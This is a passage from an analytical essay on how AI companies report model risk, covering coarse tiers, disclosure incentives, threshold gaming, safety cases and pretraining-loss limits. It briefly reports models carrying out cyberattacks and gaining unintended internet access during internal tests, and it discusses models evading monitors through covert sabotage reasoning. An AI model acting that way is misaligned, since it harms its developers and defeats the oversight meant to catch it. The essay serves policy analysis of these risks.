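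Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, and only the company knows the value. The company sends a report to a regulator, who wants to choose restrictions that match the risk. The company would prefer restrictions that suit a risk 0.05 lower. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the restrictions and what it wants, in either direction. The company therefore doesn't want the regulator to think its model is harmless, perhaps because an accident would hurt the company as well.

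The regulator can't believe exact figures. If it took them at face value, a company with a risk of 0.60 would report 0.55. If it added 0.05 to every report, the company would report 0.50. The company would lower its report to offset any correction the regulator used.

Broad tiers can avoid this problem because claiming a lower tier would make the restrictions looser than even the company wants. Suppose the tiers are 0 to 0.53, 0.53 to 0.87 and 0.87 to 1, and the regulator sets restrictions for the midpoint of whichever tier the company reports, which is about 0.27, 0.70 or 0.93. A company with a risk of 0.60 would like to be treated as 0.55. If it reports its true tier, it will be treated as 0.70, which is 0.15 higher than it wants. If it claims the lowest tier, it will be treated as 0.27, which is 0.28 lower than it wants, so it does better by telling the truth.

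Each boundary must be where the company is indifferent between the two tiers, so its preferred value there must be halfway between their midpoints. If the lower tier has width L and the upper tier has width U, the halfway point is (L − U)/4 below the boundary. The company's preferred value is 0.05 below the boundary, so L − U must be 0.2. Each tier therefore has to be 0.2 wider than the one above it. Three tiers can have widths of 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, which add up to 1 after rounding. A fourth tier would not fit, because even if the top tier had no width, the other three would need 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is more than the available 1.

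The more the two sides' interests differ, the fewer tiers the regulator can believe.

| How much lower the company wants the risk judged | Most tiers the regulator can believe | Range of the safest tier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0 to 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.53 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0 to 0.70 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 |

In the last row, the company's report tells the regulator nothing.

This is the best theoretical argument for coarse reports, but it doesn't support every set of tiers. If the regulator in the example required three equal tiers, a company with a risk between 0.33 and 0.38 would claim to be in the lowest one. The boundaries that keep a company honest may also differ from the ones a decision-maker would want, which separate models that need different safeguards.

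The companies' real tiers look a little like the ones in the model, with a broad range of lower-risk AI systems below the first threshold and narrower categories above it. But the companies had other reasons to set tiers this way, such as focusing on severe harm, so the resemblance is weak evidence that credibility played any part. The model also leaves out reputation, and a company that reports several times a year has more to lose from a lie than one that reports once. If a company wanted its systems to seem *more* dangerous, perhaps to make them sound powerful, the pattern would reverse and the riskiest tier would be the widest.

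The company also loses by being hard to believe. In the example, the three tiers leave the regulator with 19% of its original uncertainty, measured as variance. If the company could prove the exact figure, the regulator would choose better restrictions, and the company's average loss would fall by the amount of that remaining variance. The regulator would still treat the model as 0.05 riskier than the company wanted, but would no longer group it with very different models. A company that expects to be in this position therefore has a selfish reason to let auditors in.

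### What silence means when outsiders can check

Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, consider sellers who know more about their products than buyers do, and who can withhold information but can't lie about it. Both conclude that sceptical buyers can get the sellers to reveal everything.

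Suppose several companies report only that their models are in the safest tier, which covers risks from 0 to 0.53. Readers assume an average risk of about 0.27. A company whose risk is 0.10 can look safer by publishing its evidence. Once such companies publish, those that stay silent look riskier on average, and a company at 0.20 gains from publishing too. This continues until only companies at the top of the tier have nothing to gain, so readers can take silence to mean a risk of about 0.53.

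This reasoning holds only if readers know that the company has the evidence and publishing it does the company no harm. If publishing revealed trade secrets, and this harmed a company as much as being judged 0.05 riskier, companies between 0.43 and 0.53 would stay silent. A company at 0.43 would do equally well by publishing or staying silent, because readers would assume that silent companies were at 0.48 on average. Readers would still judge a silent company riskier than one that published, but they would no longer assume it was at 0.53.

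Anthropic's August 2026 report on AI-accelerated research fits this well. A reader who followed Grossman and Milgrom would have guessed that the unpublished speed-up was just below 2, as it was in the private version. The well-informed people who expected much less may not have read the missing figure as a warning, or may have assumed Anthropic would withhold it from competitors whatever it was. Outsiders can infer less from a company's silence when it has more good reasons for secrecy.

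Independent reviewers can help because they see material that the public can't. When Anthropic's policy requires an outside review, the reviewers must comment publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any of them bear on the reviewers' disagreements with the report. Since July 2026, Anthropic has also had to disclose at a high level where it has redacted the public version. Readers can then at least tell whether the company redacted a subject or never examined it.

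The credibility argument for coarse reports therefore gets weaker as auditors gain access, but more so for some claims than for others. Auditors can confirm refusal rates, test scores and the number of conversations that filters cover. They have much less evidence for checking a company's estimate of how many people would attempt a biological attack. For judgments of that kind, Crawford and Sobel's problem may remain even after a thorough audit.

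### The temptation to land just below a threshold

Fixed tiers also give companies a very strong incentive to understate risk when a model is just over a threshold, and usually none otherwise. Suppose that, under a gradual rule, the cost of a company's safeguards rises in proportion to its risk estimate. Understating the estimate by 5% then saves about 5% of the cost. With a single threshold, the same understatement saves nothing for most models, but it saves the whole cost for a model just over the threshold. Auditors can therefore concentrate on models near a threshold, provided that the company tells them how close each model is.

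A company can get a model under a threshold without falsifying anything, by putting less effort into drawing out the model's full abilities, reading an ambiguous definition narrowly, or repeating a noisy test. Suppose a model's true score is above the threshold by half the standard error of the test. One test will put it below the threshold 31% of the time. If the company runs three independent tests and reports the lowest result, the chance rises to 67%.

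Anthropic gave this kind of incentive as one reason for rewriting its policy. Williams and Freund explain that under the old version, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could require very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. The public record does not show Anthropic acting on this incentive. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both moved models into a higher biology tier without being sure the models belonged there.

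Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy guarded against the problem by requiring a "cannot rule out" finding unless the company could show that a model was far enough below a threshold. This put the burden of proof on the company, so a weak or ambiguous test no longer helped it avoid safeguards. But the company still had to decide how far below was far enough, and the same temptation applied to that decision.

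Another way to reduce the temptation is to attach weaker obligations to crossing a threshold, as version 3.0 did. Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically accelerated AI research would have required, at a minimum, security capable of stopping states from stealing its weights. Anthropic now recommends that level of security for the whole industry but does not promise to reach it alone. When it announced in November 2026 that it had met its research threshold, it therefore took on fewer obligations than it would have a year earlier. The change may have made Anthropic more willing to be candid, but the threshold now provides less protection.

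## What could be reported alongside the tiers?

A company can keep a fixed threshold for when stronger safeguards must start and publish more detail alongside it. Companies and researchers have tried or proposed several ways to do this. They differ in how informative they would be, how many resources they would need and how easily a company could manipulate them.

### Ratings in words

Anthropic's Risk Reports rate each type of threat in words. These ratings can account for safeguards and how a model tends to behave, which capability tiers leave out, and they don't change the thresholds. But a scale that starts at "very low" is also a set of tiers. The table shows Anthropic's ratings of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. The oldest rating is from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

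| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low", but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | "Low" |

Anthropic needed finer distinctions than its own scale allowed. It added a qualifier to the label for Opus 4.6, and when it thought the risk had risen with Mythos Preview, it kept the same label and changed the qualifier.

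In August Anthropic changed the label itself to "low", although it thought its arguments still supported "very low". As Mowshowitz quotes the report, "we assess risk to be only low due to increased uncertainty". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent security incidents, in which three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. The two explanations are compatible. According to Mowshowitz, models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic discovered the break-ins only after events at OpenAI prompted it to search its records. Anthropic's case for low risk depends on noticing misbehaviour, so a break-in that Anthropic missed weakens the case even if it did little damage.

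Uncertainty can be a good reason to raise a risk rating. In the earlier example, both models had a median risk of 1%, but the one with the wider range had a higher average risk and so a higher expected harm.

A reader who sees only "low" can't tell whether Anthropic thinks its models have become more dangerous or has become less sure how dangerous they are. More dangerous models need stronger safeguards, whereas better monitoring and testing might resolve the uncertainty with less effort. Anthropic also seems to have treated uncertainty inconsistently in the report. According to ai.rud.is, it kept its rating for automated research at "low" despite becoming less confident in that rating. The UN's climate panel avoids this problem by rating likelihood and confidence on separate scales, and Anthropic could do the same in its Risk Reports.

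The ratings are also hard to combine. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is set out like a calculation. For each kind of misalignment, it considers how likely the problem is, how much harm it would do and how much of that harm safeguards would fail to prevent. But it gives these inputs in words, calling unknown, severe misalignment across a broad range of situations "very unlikely" and harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Reading these phrases as 1% and 70% gives a 0.3% chance of unmitigated misalignment, while reading them as 10% and 55% gives 4.5%, 15 times as high. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", so the total could not have been "very low" whatever the other arguments showed.

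METR reviewed this chapter in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight, because they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it but did neither, and METR kept all its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments. Reviewers who see only the report can judge whether its argument supports the rating, but they can't check that argument against test records or monitoring logs. For its November review of the research chapter, METR had extensive non-public data and could estimate the speed-up itself.

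### Early warnings and precursor capabilities

Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds to warn staff that a model is getting close to a main threshold. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers of less advanced models, similarly begins with cheap preliminary tests and places "pre-hazard" thresholds below the main ones. The main threshold still determines when safeguards must start. This approach requires some extra testing and produces some false alarms.

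An alert threshold has to sit far enough below the main threshold to leave time to build safeguards. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, which would be about a month of progress. At that pace, if safeguards take six months to build, the alert would have to sit at least nine points below the main threshold. If progress then doubled in speed, those nine points would give only three months' notice. Capabilities also advance in jumps. Mowshowitz describes the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as several release cycles' worth of progress, and a jump that large could carry a model past both thresholds at once. A company therefore has to adjust its alert thresholds as the pace changes, and should keep them at least as far below the main threshold as the size of its largest recent jump.

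In 2025, Matteo Pistillo proposed the finer approach of tracking precursor capabilities, the component skills that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. In OpenAI's cybersecurity scores, for example, GPT-6 Sol, the High model, came fairly close to Astra at finding flaws in browser components but almost never broke through software barriers. From a list of component skills, a defender could see that GPT-6 Sol mainly lacked the ability to break through those barriers.

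Precursors can also explain why a dangerous ability seems to appear suddenly. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a model that fails any of them fails altogether. If it succeeds at each step half the time, it completes 3% of attacks. At 70% per step it completes 17%, and at 90% it completes 59%. Someone who tests only whole attacks will see almost nothing for a long time and then a rapid rise, but someone who tracks the steps will see steady progress throughout. (Real steps are not independent, and a model may be able to retry them, so the actual figures would differ.)

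However, each skill needs its own test, and those tests can also become saturated. A detailed list of missing skills could also help attackers by showing them which human experts to recruit. For biology, a company might have to share the list only with governments and auditors.

### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the debate about applying safety cases to frontier AI is still young. Google DeepMind already requires a safety case at its Critical thresholds, and in September 2026 OpenAI was working on similar rules for large training runs. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to share their safety cases, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with any future regulation.

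A safety case can show outsiders which assumptions its conclusion depends on, so they can dispute specific claims rather than only an overall rating such as "low". Anthropic's misalignment chapter has eight main claims, and the first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning about sabotage without leaving signs that monitors could detect. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Mowshowitz accepts the claim for current models but rejects the claim that the eight routes to catastrophe Anthropic examined are a sufficient guide to the rest.

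Shared assumptions can matter more than the strength of any individual safeguard. Suppose three safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. But if all three depend on monitoring, and there is a 5% chance that a model can evade every monitor, the chance that all three fail is at least 5%. A safety case that states the assumption that monitoring works lets readers find this problem, but they still need an estimate to judge how serious it is.

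Safety cases take a lot of work to write and read. The August Risk Report runs to 186 pages and covers events only up to 15 July. Safety cases also require judgement about what counts as a good enough argument, so a company that promises only to write one still has considerable freedom. They are therefore more useful for explaining a decision than for triggering one.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

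On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed tracking pretraining loss, a continuous measure that companies could share (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.90 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.70 means about 50%.

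OpenAI published pretraining losses for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on its own computer code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one. A tier would not show this change until a model crossed the next threshold.

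Pachocki wants to keep fixed triggers. The proposal includes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that companies would promise not to cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. Such a limit is a threshold, but everyone can see how close each company is to it.

Loss per token is hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) objects that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. A company that splits the passage into 1,500 tokens would report 0.80, while one that splits it into 2,000 would report 0.60 and appear to be well past a limit of 0.70. Dividing the total loss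 by the number of characters instead would give both models the same score. The companies would also have to test their models on the same text.

A more serious problem is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to the proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. Loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for good results. Companies can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. And a limit could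 push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

The table gives some of the figures, with capability measured on Anthropic's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores 12 points below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise notes that loss barely distinguishes GPT-4 from GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later. He also quotes AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Without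 such predictions, a company can't use a model's loss to work out which safeguards it needs.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that companies could use the time under a limit to find better ways of training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call the resulting stock of unused discoveries an overhang. Capabilities could jump if a company later broke the limit or the industry relaxed it. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal if a reasonable third party decides whether companies are complying, because it would provide more time and companies could add other limits later.

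Kaplan's alternative is to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's doubling rule already addresses the last of these. A capability index includes gains from reinforcement learning and can come with a range. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with a range of 151.54 to 158.38. But an index can miss specialised abilities. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index, but it scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3% on a test of whether a model could stand in for the company's researchers. A general measure is useful for showing the pace of progress, but companies still need separate tests for each dangerous ability.

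### What one entry could look like

A company could put the most useful parts of these designs into a short entry for each model and type of threat. The example below covers an invented model's cybersecurity risk on 1 March. The company has a test of 40 difficult attacks, and it expects a model at the next threshold to solve about 30 of them.

| Field | Entry | Decision it would inform |
|---|---|---|
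| Tier | High | Which safeguards the company must have now |
| Chance that the model is already over the next threshold | 4% on average (individual assessors: 1% to 10%) | Whether to test further or add safeguards early |
| Distance to the next threshold | Solves 22 attacks, 8 short of the expected level | How often to test new versions |
| Expected date when a successor will cross | 1 July (1 May to 1 November) | When the company, its customers and governments should start preparing |
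| State of safeguards | Filters cover 98% of traffic; outside testers got past them in 3 of 300 attempts; security for the next tier needs five more months | Whether to widen access, and whether to delay the successor |

The tier works as it does now. If the model crosses the threshold, the company must add the required safeguards, whatever the other fields contain.

The 4% estimate could save money even though it doesn't trigger anything. In the earlier "cannot rule out" example, extra safeguards cost $50 million a year and were worth buying if the chance that the model was over the threshold exceeded 6.25%. At 4%, the company would do better without them, at an expected loss of $40 million. A conclusive test would let the company buy them only if the model was over the threshold, which would cut the expected loss to $10 million. The test is therefore worth up to $30 million. The range also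 shows that at least one assessor thinks the company should already have the safeguards, and an auditor could ask why.

The expected date is projected from the pace of recent models, which have solved about two more attacks each month. At that pace, a gap of eight should close in four months. It would take two months at four attacks a month and eight months at one. Since the new security needs five months, the company has to speed up that work or expect to hold back the successor for about a month. With the tier alone, the company would not have seen a problem until July. A hospital or bank that relies on old software could use the same date to decide when to replace it.

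The safeguards field is the only one that describes how well the company is protecting the model today. If three of 300 attempts succeed, the true success rate for those attacks is probably between 0.2% and 2.9%. To report that filters cover 98% of traffic, someone has to measure their coverage, which might have revealed the gap in Anthropic's filters for contractors much sooner. A regulator could also ask whose traffic makes up the other 2%.

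### What more detail would cost

Companies worry that publishing more detail would help competitors. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave rivals a clearer picture of its position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Anthropic published its own curve 12 days later, which suggests that some numbers are less sensitive than companies usually assume. A summary figure also reveals much less than the methods behind it. The expected date of crossing a threshold may be more sensitive because it gives some indication of a company's plans, and publishing the distance to a biological threshold could encourage attackers to wait for the next model. A company could publish the date and distance as broad ranges and give the exact figures to auditors and governments.

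Once a number affects what a company may do, the company has a reason to manipulate it. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model trained never to produce the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter, so it would appear to be nowhere near a limit even if it were extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot this trick, but finding subtler ones would require inspecting the training data and methods. Larsen and colleagues still think a loss limit is harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case, because it uses a concrete measure. In the sample entry, a company could make the distance look greater by choosing a harder test or putting less effort into drawing out the model's abilities. Fixing the test in advance and recording every change to it would make this easier to detect.

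Extra detail could also weaken the threshold. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a company's threshold but seemed harmless, the company would reword the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. With a published probability, executives could also dismiss the result by arguing that the model is "only" 55% likely to have crossed it. One solution is to let the extra fields bring safeguards forward but never postpone them. The drawback is that the company would sometimes keep safeguards that its own estimates no longer justified.

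Companies already run the tests and know what safeguards they have, so filling in the distance and safeguards fields would mostly mean publishing existing information. Estimating the probability would take new work, and a poor estimate would be of little use. When METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's staff survey in May, it cited its own research showing that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Filling in five fields would still take far less work than writing a 186-page report, and a company could limit the probability estimate to models near a threshold.

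Readers may also trust the numbers too much. "4%" looks like a measurement, even when it is the average of a few people's guesses. Rounding to one significant figure and printing the range beside it would help, but the assessors also need a track record. They can build one by predicting the next model's test score and the date when a successor will solve 30 attacks. If their 90% ranges are accurate, about 18 out of 20 should contain the right answer. If only 12 do, bad luck is very unlikely to be the reason (accurate ranges would do this badly less than one time in 2,000 if the questions are independent), and readers should assume that the other ranges are too narrow. Success on these questions would be weaker evidence about the 4%, because people who predict test scores well may still misjudge what a model could do to a real target.
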